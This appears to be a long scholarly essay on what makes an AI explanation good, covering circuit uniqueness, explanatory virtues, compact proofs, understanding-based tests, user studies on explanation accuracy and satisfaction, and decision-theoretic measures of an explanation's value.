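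Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the description predicts. A network that stored the eight scores in a list would pass any input-output test but fail this one, because it never computes a subtotal.

It still does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and learned to compute whether exactly one of two inputs was on. A network could do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or check for each input being on alone.

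In one search, Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, then for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. They found many such circuits, and a single circuit had many valid interpretations. In the other search, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying them out. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, each in several places.

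In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested whether this also happens outside toy networks, using three small pre-trained language models. He gave them two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question he selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model came to prefer the intermediate answer (France) to the final one (Paris). Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

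Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that reversed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed it, so it would have been false to claim that one particular group was responsible. He measured reversals by comparing the model's scores for the two answers, and did not check the separate subsets by having the model write out a reply.

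*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) suggests that larger networks will have the same problem. It proves that if small parts of the network contribute roughly additively to the output, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same result.

Sometimes a better experiment removes the ambiguity. For example, the bank records debt twice and penalises an applicant if either figure is high. As long as the figures agree, "the model uses the first figure" and "the model uses the second figure" both predict every decision. The true explanation includes both figures, so choosing the smallest circuit eliminates it and leaves the other two. But if a researcher lowers only the first figure, the penalty stays, which refutes the explanation that mentions only that figure.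 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a proof for a network of this form, and adds that finding a set of interventions that would settle the matter in larger networks is an unsolved problem.

In other cases the circuits may differ only in where they are. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which is critical of circuit evidence, says the strongest objection to its own approach is that different-looking circuits may carry out the same computation. If they do, a regulator who wants to know what a model computes could ignore the difference, but it would still matter to a developer who wants to remove a faulty component.

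Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations have to be unique. They say researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict or control a model. Researchers who want more need another reason to prefer one remaining explanation to another, and the scientific virtues are supposed to provide it.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi first say which explanations are eligible. A valid mechanistic explanation must meet four conditions:

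- It is *model-level*, so it concerns the network itself and not, for example, the software that picks words from the network's output.
- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, so it traces a chain of steps from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*, so some possible observation would count against it.

These conditions exclude nearly everything a bank would tell a loan applicant. Neither a SHAP value nor "you would have got the loan with less debt" describes any steps. The framework is a proposal for judging rival mechanisms and barely covers the other kinds of explanation.

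Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank valid explanations by combining criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The Bayesian criteria include whatever raises the probability of an explanation, such as fitting the data and making precise predictions. Thomas Kuhn's criteria are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change their details at will and still account for the facts. In the nomological tradition, good explanations appeal to general laws.

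Four of their formulas use this notation. E is the explanation, x the observations it was built to explain, xᵢ one of those observations, and y observations made later. P(x | E) is the probability of x if E is true, and k(E) measures how complex E is.

- Accuracy = P(x | E)
- Co-explanation = log [ P(x | E) ÷ the product of all the P(xᵢ | E) ]
- Fruitfulness = P(y | E)
- E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise log P(x | E) − k(E)

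Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for the observations together than one at a time. To see how the formulas work, take a small network with three on/off inputs, a, b and c. A researcher has tested the four cases in which c is off, and the network answered "yes" when a and b matched and "no" when they differed. She considers two explanations:

- *Comparison*: the network compares a with b and ignores c. It gives one answer when they match and the other when they differ.
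- *Lookup*: the network has a separate stored answer for each case.

Neither explanation says in advance which answer goes with which case, so each answer on its own has a probability of one half.

| | Comparison | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Co-explanation (in bits, using logarithms to base 2) | 3 | 0 |
| Fruitfulness on the other four cases, given the first four | 1 | 1/16 |

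If the network compares its inputs, one answer fixes the other three, so the four observed answers have a joint probability of 1/2. If it looks up each answer separately, the answers are like four coin tosses, and their joint probability is 1/16. The researcher then tests the cases with c on and finds the same pattern, which the comparison explanation predicted with certainty.

The formulas work less well once she fills in the details. Suppose she specifies the comparison explanation as "yes when they match" and the lookup explanation as a list of the four answers she has seen. Both now have an accuracy of 1, and both have a co-explanation of zero, because they predict each observation perfectly on its own and considering the observations together can't improve the predictions. The comparison explanation lost all its co-explanation when she made it more specific, though it connects the cases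 as well as it did before. The two explanations still differ in fruitfulness.

The test for hard-to-varyness has a similar problem. If the list's complexity is one bit per answer, it scores 0 − 4 = −4. Changing an answer contradicts the data, deleting one lowers complexity and fit by one bit each, and adding one raises complexity by a bit without improving fit. No small change raises the score, so the list counts as hard to vary under the formula. Yet if the network had given different answers, the researcher could have written those down instead, which is the fault Deutsch complains about. The formula does rule out explanations with useless additions, such as "yes when they match, except on Sundays", since deleting the exception would raise the score.

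### How four methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to assess which virtues four methods favour. They base their verdicts on a written rubric with three grades and do not calculate the formulas.

| Method | Favours | Neglects or leaves in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (sorting inputs or activations into groups and treating each group alike) | testable predictions, some compression | causal mechanism; possibly fruitfulness |
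| Sparse autoencoders | accuracy, simplicity, testable predictions | being hard to vary |
| Circuit analysis | testable predictions, faithfulness under intervention | unification, co-explanation, general laws |
| Compact proofs | accuracy, simplicity, precision | no known way to scale to much larger models |

They object that some of the features found by sparse autoencoders may hardly affect what the network does, so a researcher could change them without consequence. (Whether the features help with practical tasks is a separate question.) Researchers also tend to add features without a clear justification. They usually study circuits one task at a time, so an explanation gets no credit for using components that also explain another task. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a case where two unrelated tasks in a language model shared about 78 per cent of their most important attention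 heads.

Compact proofs come out best. Jaburi helped to develop them, but there is a good argument for them that doesn't depend on the framework.

### Turning understanding into a guarantee

A compact proof tests an explanation by how much computation the explanation saves. Suppose someone wants a guarantee that a permutation network is accurate. She can run it on all 14,400 pairs of permutations without understanding how it works. If she does understand it, she should be able to prove its accuracy with less computation.

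Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation of it and returns a figure that the network's accuracy cannot be below. It has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation says.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this margin.
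4. Count the inputs for which the margin is greater than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also get the right answer. The second step saves work because, according to the arrow explanation, every pair of permutations has the same margin, so the program has to check only one pair.

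The program must return a valid guarantee even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, typically because the idealised network is too different from the real one. This requirement is a much better safeguard than asking whether an explanation seems convincing.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were perfectly accurate. The program that used the arrow explanation took 0.75 seconds, and its average guarantee was 50.4 per cent. That average is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. When they inspected the networks, they found that 45 did not work as the explanation said, a gap in their understanding that the failed proofs had revealed.

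The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't refute it. To get a guarantee, someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and a clumsy translation can give a weak guarantee even when the explanation is good. So a weak guarantee is only poor evidence against an explanation, although a strong one is good evidence for it.

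The method is hard to apply to a bank's model because there is no easy way to get the correct answers about which applicants will repay. One could try to prove other properties of the model, such as that more debt never raises a score.

### Whether the virtues indicate truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. Virtues therefore indicate truth by definition, but one can still doubt that simplicity is a virtue. They mostly refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the defence.

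Their appendix gives the example of a complete record of every calculation the network performs on an input. This record is certainly true, and they accept that it is a valid explanation, but they say it is not a good one because it is far too complex. If we already know that an explanation is true, its complexity can't be a sign that it is false. The problem with the record is that nobody can learn much from it. Simplicity seems to be valued here both as evidence about the network and as a help to the reader, and each of these needs its own argument.

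Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: parsimony (the number of things an explanation mentions), conciseness (the number of bits needed to state it) and complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). These can conflict. Suppose one sparse autoencoder explains an activation with two features from a set of a million, and another uses five features from a set of a hundred. The first explanation is more parsimonious, but naming its features takes about 40 bits (about 20 for each choice from a million), while naming the second's takes about 33 (just under 7 for each choice from a hundred). Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer conciseness for sparse autoencoders and say it solves several practical problems, but they consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

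Most seriously, a network need not be simple. The permutation networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn to handle new ones, which researchers call grokking. For a long stretch of training, the less elegant explanation is the true one. The calculation for the three-input network obscured this possibility because it treated a lookup network's answers as coin tosses, but training pushes a network towards the right answers however it stores them. If the network had been trained on all eight cases, a lookup table would have given the same eight answers, and the researcher would have had to look inside the network to tell the difference.

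There is some evidence on the other side, because training does favour a kind of simplicity in the permutation networks. Two of the matrix systems available to these networks have matrices of the same size, but the networks learn one far more often. Wu and colleagues explain that the common one shuffles five arrows and needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare one shuffles ten and needs at least 100. More generally, the networks learn systems with fewer arrows more often, whereas matrix size does not predict how often they learn a system. But researchers had to study the networks to find out which kind of simplicity training favours.

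This suggests a more modest version of the third view. If researchers knew which structures training tends to produce, they could better judge how likely a proposed mechanism is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that general laws of training are emerging. It compares the study of these laws to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The laws mostly describe coarse averages, such as how a network's performance changes with its size, so they cannot yet help researchers choose between two circuits.

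### Claims that can fail

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for only some of the virtues on the full list. It argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but does not require them to be simple. This is part of a wider movement for higher scientific standards in the field, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent calls for them.

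Lee and colleagues give the example of a model translating "the doctor" into Spanish, which needs a gender. One neuron makes the model use the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might then respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to males, in which case it may not be. More examples of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would, because the two explanations predict different things there.

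In Yavuz's work, a sharper test changed the interpretation of a result. He found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when he gave the neurons the values they had for a different capital, nothing changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and he found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

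Reproducibility is harder to interpret because it can mean two things. If it means that other researchers should reach the same result on the same network, it is a fair demand that circuit research often fails to meet. *Explanation Multiplicity* varies seven choices an analyst must make and concludes that circuit evidence does not hold up under defensible changes to them. But if reproducibility means finding the same mechanism in every network trained on the task, a true explanation may not be reproducible. The arrow explanation is accurate for about half of the permutation networks, and it is still true of those networks even though it does not fit the rest.

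## Fourth view: an explanation succeeds when its recipient understands

On the fourth view, an explanation fails if its recipient doesn't understand it, even if it is faithful to the model and answers a precise question, because people ask for explanations in order to understand something. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) that researchers have no well-defined goal until they work out what it is to understand a model or a decision. He adds that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model isn't supposed to become a computer scientist, so the understanding we should expect depends on who needs it.

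### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complains that most XAI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. He finds that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

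Explanations are contrastive in the way van Fraassen described. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" usually means why it chose that label rather than some alternative, such as "beetle". The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for answering such questions is to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the alternative. Eight legs can explain why the program chose "spider" over "beetle", since beetles have six. But the number of legs can't explain why it chose "fly" over "beetle", because both have six.

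Explanations are selective because people want one or two causes out of very many. Miller mentions a story about a fatal car accident that contains more than 30 causes in only a few paragraphs. People tend to pick causes that are abnormal or deliberate. They attribute the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to its faulty seals rather than to oxygen in the atmosphere, which was also necessary but is present at every launch. In one experiment, participants read about a man who got home late and found his wife dying. He had met unusual traffic, among other delays, and had chosen to stop at a bar. When the experimenters asked which event they would undo, the participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar.

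Finally, explanations are social because the explainer adapts them to what the other person already believes. In Miller's imagined conversation about the spider, the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Telling every user this in advance would have been tedious, but this user needed to know it.

These findings describe which explanations people ask for and accept, and people sometimes accept wrong ones. Miller describes experiments in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. Many chose the single disease even when she gave them figures showing that the combination was more likely. A program designed to give the explanations people prefer would therefore sometimes give them the wrong diagnosis.

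Miller holds that a good explanation must be true, but that truth alone is not enough. He also suggests that if the goal is to create trust, a system might rank simplicity and fit with people's existing beliefs above likelihood. The bank's false letter about income was simple and fitted what the applicant already believed, so this advice needs a safeguard against false explanations.

### Testing whether someone has grasped an explanation

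Kim wants to judge explanations by their effect on people without approving of deceptive ones. He asks why we wouldn't hypnotise oncologists if the only aim were to make them trust a diagnostic program. He proposes testing what people can do with an explanation instead of asking how they feel about it.

He borrows the example of a climate scientist who tells her young son that the world has warmed because of greenhouse gases. The boy believes her and can repeat what she said. But if he has no idea how the gases cause warming, he can't work out what would have happened without them, so he doesn't yet understand. Kim's "grasp-ability test" has three conditions:

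- The recipient can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
- The explanation is reasonably accurate about the internal workings of the AI, though it need not be strictly true.
- The recipient does not get the answers right by luck. An examiner can check this by asking several questions or varying the same one.

For example, a program labels a bird a cardinal instead of a scarlet tanager because the bird does not have black wings. Someone who understands this explanation will know that black wings would have made the label "cardinal" less likely.

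The test correctly rejects the bank's false letter. If an examiner asked the applicant what would happen with a typical income, she would say that she would get the loan. But the model would give her 0.56, and the bank would refuse her. Her satisfaction with the letter doesn't affect the test result. However, the examiner can mark her answer only by finding out what the model would do, so a test of understanding still needs true information about the model.

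Kim's other example shows how such a test can go wrong. A black applicant suspects that a bank's AI rejected his mortgage application because of his race. The bank investigates and finds that the AI had linked African American names with postcodes where many people are poor. Kim would test the applicant's understanding by asking whether a whiter-sounding name would have made approval more or less likely. He could have answered that before the bank's explanation, because he already suspected discrimination. A fairer test would have him answer questions both before and after the explanation. It would also need more than a single two-option question, because a guess is right half the time, while the chance of guessing ten in a row is less than one in a thousand.

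Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also define understanding in terms of abilities, so how well someone understands a model depends on the person as well as the model. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) treats a model as more or less of a black box depending on people's mental capacity and background knowledge. A points table may be transparent to a credit officer but opaque to an applicant who doesn't know what "revolving credit" means.

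This creates a practical difficulty, because a bank can check that a letter is true before sending it but must test people to find out whether they understand it. Kim suggests that regulators set a minimum score for each field. Regulators would also have to decide which people to test and how many must pass.

### Coherence in place of correctness

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, go further than Kim and leave correctness out of their definition of success. An explanation gives its recipient a mental model, which is her idea of why the system behaves as it does. They call the explanation successful if this mental model is coherent, meaning nothing else she observes of the system's behaviour contradicts it. If she finds a contradiction, she can revise her mental model and ask for more explanation, so success may take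 several rounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg, who co-wrote the paper, had defended faithfulness as a standard in 2020. They now regard it as useful but not necessary, partly because complete faithfulness is probably out of reach, as they had already argued. They add that people routinely accept each other's explanations without any guarantee of correctness. People can still look for contradictions and, if a long enough search finds none, treat the explanation as correct enough. The paper leaves it to society or regulators to decide how long the search should be.

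The proposal is most useful for predicting how people will misread an explanation. Suppose a network classifies a cat in a photograph as a carnivore, and a researcher reports that it detected the concept "whiskers". The reader assumes that the network detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of grass in the background for whiskers. If so, the reader will be surprised when the network also classifies a tortoise on a lawn as a carnivore, since tortoises have no whiskers. Jacovi and colleagues recommend that a full explanation cover what in the input affected the network, how the network represented it, and what change would have led to a different output. People tend to fill in whatever is missing with guesses based on how a person would think.

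Coherence has a serious weakness as a replacement for correctness, because it depends on how much the recipient can observe. Most applicants see only one decision. The false letter was consistent with everything our applicant knew until she had worked months of extra shifts and applied again. A researcher who can run the model thousands of times is much more likely to find a contradiction, and if she finds none, her mental model is probably roughly right about the model's behaviour. It may still be wrong about the mechanism, since a program that calculates its scores and one that looks them up can behave identically.

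Coherence is therefore better treated as evidence that an explanation is correct. People look for contradictions because they want to know whether the explanation is true, even though, as Jacovi and colleagues rightly say, they usually can't prove that it is.

### Whether understanding requires truth

There is a stronger argument for tolerating false explanations, which comes from the philosophy of science. The ideal gas law states that

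PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. Both assumptions are false. Yet a student who sees why halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure seems to understand something about real gases. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", and Páez applies her idea to opaque models.

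Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealisation to answer the objection that post-hoc explanations only rationalise what a model does. He argues that a simplified model can help people understand the original even if it calculates its outputs differently and they sometimes differ from the original's. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly answers Cynthia Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. Sullivan points out that science has not traditionally insisted on strict truth, but she also wants to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations.

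The loan model shows how an idealisation can help. LIME's simple model for our applicant starts at about 0.74, subtracts 0.07 for her income and 0.22 for her debt, and adds 0.03 for her address. It treats income and debt as if they did not interact, though they do. But across the eight rows of the original table, its score is never wrong by much more than 0.04 and is always on the correct side of the bank's threshold of 0.60. The idealisation does no harm if the applicant wants to know which of her figures would have to be typical for her to get a loan.

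Suppose the bank offers a cheaper rate to anyone who scores at least 0.75. With typical income and debt, the applicant would get 0.77 from the simple model but 0.73 from the real one. If she relied on the simple model, she would expect the cheaper rate and not get it. Whether the simple model's falsehood is harmful therefore depends on what the model is used for.

An idealisation therefore has to be harmless for the recipient's purpose, and someone has to know where it fails. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure. At a thousand atmospheres, nitrogen takes up about twice the volume the law predicts. We know where LIME's simple model fails in the loan example because there are only eight rows to check. For larger models, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) warns that most simplified stand-ins now in use lack rigorous guarantees. It also reports the objection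 that finding an explanation familiar is no reason to think one has understood it.

The bank's false letter fails on both counts, because the applicant didn't know it was false and it was false about what she wanted to know.

Some philosophers deny that falsehoods contribute to understanding. They think the gas law's false assumptions make it convenient to use, but everything the student understands comes from its true parts, such as the fact that molecules in a smaller container hit the walls more often. Likewise, LIME's simple model helps the applicant because debt really does lower her score much more than income does. This view seems right, but either way the bank has to find out which parts of the explanation people can rely on.

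The kind of understanding an explanation is supposed to give also matters. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes objectual understanding, a grasp of a subject as a whole, from explanatory understanding, a grasp of why something happens. It argues that post-hoc explanations can, under certain conditions, give scientists objectual understanding of an opaque model but not explanatory understanding.

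In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) consider simplified models useful for teaching trained professionals to predict a system's decisions and anticipate how it might break. They compare such a model to a do-it-yourself kit, which a practitioner can use to answer her own "what if" questions. But a lay person who is given the kit as if it were a finished explanation has to work out most of the explanation herself.

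An experiment that Miller describes suggests that leaving causes out of an explanation can do more damage than getting them wrong. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (how correct they were) and completeness (how many of the underlying causes they included). People formed the best mental models from explanations that were both sound and complete, but these took more effort to use. Completeness mattered more than soundness, although people trusted the system less when explanations were complete but unsound. Kulesza and colleagues still advise designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people, which is sensible advice even though no explanation can fully meet all three demands.

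### Testing explanations in science

Scientists often want to use a model to understand something else, such as a disease. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that XAI methods can help scientists achieve genuine understanding, provided that scientists use the methods as part of a wider research process and make the methods' outputs testable. Boge and Mosig also distinguish a narrow view of XAI, which covers only explanations of a model and its outputs, from a broad view, which also covers explanations of things connected with the model or its outputs.

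Suppose a network distinguishes diseased tissue from healthy tissue, and a heatmap highlights one type of cell. A biologist may well find this illuminating, especially if she already suspected those cells. To test what the heatmap suggests about the disease, she has to turn it into a claim that could be false, such as that the highlighted cells contain more of a certain protein in diseased tissue. She can then stain new samples for the protein. If she finds no difference, she should give up the claim, even if the heatmap is perfectly faithful to the network.

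### Satisfaction ratings and prediction tests

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people whether they understand. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, for example, people rate how far they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that it has enough detail. The scale is widely used, but Baer and colleagues point out that nobody has validated it psychometrically. The main alternative is forward simulation, in which researchers hide the AI's output and ask people to predict it.

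In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared ratings with performance in a chess experiment. They recruited people online and taught them about forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which stop a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one. In up to ten practice puzzles, a computer assistant recommended the best move whenever a player made a mistake. Some players got no explanation, some got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the rest got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help. Players scored more for solving a puzzle quickly and in fewer moves.

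| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test puzzles, players who had received useful explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones (p = 0.02), but not significantly better than those with none. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or with the assistant, or in how well they thought the assistant explained its moves. A researcher who used only these ratings would have missed the benefit of useful explanations over empty ones.

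In their abstract, Shymanski and colleagues make the much stronger claim that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality. Their experiment does not support this, because neither kind of explanation made players significantly more satisfied than no explanation at all. They suggest that the explanations may have annoyed players, since most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

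They also conclude that empty explanations satisfy people as much as useful ones, but they infer this only from the lack of a significant difference. With 32 and 35 people in those two groups, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Another problem is that they discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because the players had not finished, had taken too long, or had made too many mistakes. A third is that the puzzles tested whether people had learned some chess, not whether they understood the program that recommended the moves.

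Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted charts avoids several of these problems. Its 200 participants had university degrees and lived in the UK or the US, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Each chart showed a wandering line with either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). The line had other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the highlighting to know where to look. They still had to work out that the line's shape there decided the class. After 20 practice charts with feedback, they predicted the simulated classifier's decisions on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of these right.

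| Overlap between highlight and decisive region | People | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Compared with perfect highlighting, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70 per cent overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55 per cent. These are large effects, of 0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations. The drop of 6.6 points at 85 per cent is harder to interpret, because the confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out drops of ten points or more, and could rule out a drop that large between 70 and 55 per cent overlap. The chess study needed a test of this kind to show that empty and useful explanations were equally satisfying.

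The averages combine people who worked out the pattern with people who did not. With perfect highlighting, fewer than half of the participants (23 of 51) got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, and many others did little better than chance. At 70 and 55 per cent, nobody got more than 15 right. A correct explanation made it possible to understand the classifier but did not guarantee that people would.

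Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how well they did. With perfect highlighting, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 per cent overlap 40 per cent still agreed, and at 55 per cent overlap 37 per cent did, although both groups predicted barely better than chance. People who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better when the highlighting was perfect, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43, but most of the correlations were close to zero when it was less accurate. Satisfaction ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were wrong, which is when researchers most need a warning.

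Every participant saw some highlighting, so the experiment couldn't test whether inaccurate highlights are worse than none. It also used a simulated classifier that followed one simple rule, and the inaccurate highlights were only shifted to one side, whereas real methods make messier errors. An earlier study by Julien Colin and colleagues, which used real explanation methods on images, found no clear link between correctness scores and people's ability to predict the model. But the explanations in that study also differed in appearance and complexity, which may have hidden an effect.

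Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Of the 23 people who did best with perfect highlighting, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one, and 2 could not name any. Some may have understood the rule but been unable to state it. Others may have learned to read the highlighted charts without forming a correct idea of how the classifier worked. That skill might be enough for someone who only has to predict the classifier's next decision, but a developer who wants to fix the classifier needs to know the rule.

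## Fifth view: an explanation is worth the better decisions it allows

On the fifth view, the point of explaining a model to someone is to help them decide what to do. If a doctor understands a diagnostic model after an explanation but treats her patients exactly as before, the explanation was, on this view, worth nothing.

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) defends the general idea behind this view. It starts from the principle of rationality that, given an end, we ought to adopt means if and only if they further it. In XAI, the means are methods such as LIME, and the immediate end is to explain some aspect of a model to someone. If a loan applicant knows nothing about machine learning and wants to know why the bank refused her, a detailed account of the model's internal workings is the wrong means. If she is interested in machine learning, she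 may want that account as well. So knowing who the recipient is is not enough to choose a method.

Most people want an explanation to serve some further goal, and Buchholz advises choosing the explanation that suits that goal. He thinks counterfactuals suit an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, but not one who wants a different decision next time, because counterfactuals ignore the side effects of what she does to get it. This is too sweeping, because if she can pay off her debt without changing her income or address, the counterfactual gives her the right advice.

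His principle sorts methods into those that further an end and those that don't. But one method may further it much more than another, and a hospital choosing between them needs to know how much more.

### Putting a number on an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses statistical decision theory to measure the value of an explanation. A decision task consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before any evidence comes in, and a utility function u(a, s), which scores action a in state s. A signal is anything the decision-maker observes before acting.

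To value a signal, they imagine an ideal Bayesian agent. This agent knows how often each signal goes with each state, updates her beliefs correctly, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Her average score without any signal is

R(nothing) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)],

and with signal V it is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V] ].

The value of the signal is the difference between the two.

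The main example is a doctor who must decide whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if she doesn't. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients have the disease and skipping the biopsy scores 0.5. Performing a biopsy on everyone would score 0.3 on average and performing it on nobody would score 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5.

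Now suppose that X-rays show a shadow in 30 per cent of patients, and that 80 per cent of these patients are ill. Fewer than 9 per cent of the others are. The ideal agent operates only on patients with a shadow, and scores

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59.

The X-ray is therefore worth 0.09.

That figure depends heavily on the utility function. If not operating scored 0.9, the agent would never operate, since operating even on patients with a shadow would score only 0.8 on average, and the same X-ray would be worth nothing. The function also gives the same 0.5 to an ill patient who goes without an operation and a healthy patient who is spared one, which few doctors would accept.

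When the right utility function is uncertain, Guo and colleagues propose taking the signal's lowest value across all possible trade-offs. Under their formula, however, this lowest value is always zero, because the range includes trade-offs so extreme that one action is best whatever the signal shows. A researcher would have to limit the range to trade-offs that a doctor could defend.

They then define three values for an explanation. To illustrate them, suppose that doctors overlook some shadows and imagine others. They operate on 30 per cent of patients, but only 60 per cent of those are ill, so they score 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53. If a heatmap draws their attention to the shadows, 70 per cent of the patients they operate on are ill, and their score rises to 0.56.

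| Value of explanation | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(nothing) | 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09 |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(H) | 0.59 − 0.53 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | B(with) − B(without) | 0.56 − 0.53 = 0.03 |

X is all the information about the patient, here just the X-ray. H is the decisions people make without the explanation, and the ideal agent treats those decisions as a signal. B is the average score people actually achieve.

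The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the information about individual patients. It doesn't depend on the explanation, so a researcher can calculate it before she chooses a method. If it is tiny, she should look for another task. The human-complementary value is what remains to be gained after accounting for what people already know. The behavioural value is the effect of the explanation in a randomised experiment, and it can be negative.

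The comparison between the three is the best thing about this proposal. It shows that the heatmap gave these doctors a gain of 0.03, half of the 0.06 that was the most any explanation could have given them. Without the comparison, 0.03 would sound trivial.

### Why an ideal agent would not need the explanation

Guo and colleagues prove a result that seems to make explanations pointless. Let X be the inputs, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation that a program computes from X and Ŷ. Then

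R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An ideal agent who has the inputs x and the prediction ŷ gains nothing from the explanation z. Once x and ŷ are fixed, the program produces the same z whether the patient is ill or healthy, so z can't change the probability that she is ill. LIME samples randomly, but the randomness doesn't depend on whether she is ill, so it doesn't help either. By the same reasoning, an agent who has all the inputs doesn't need the prediction.

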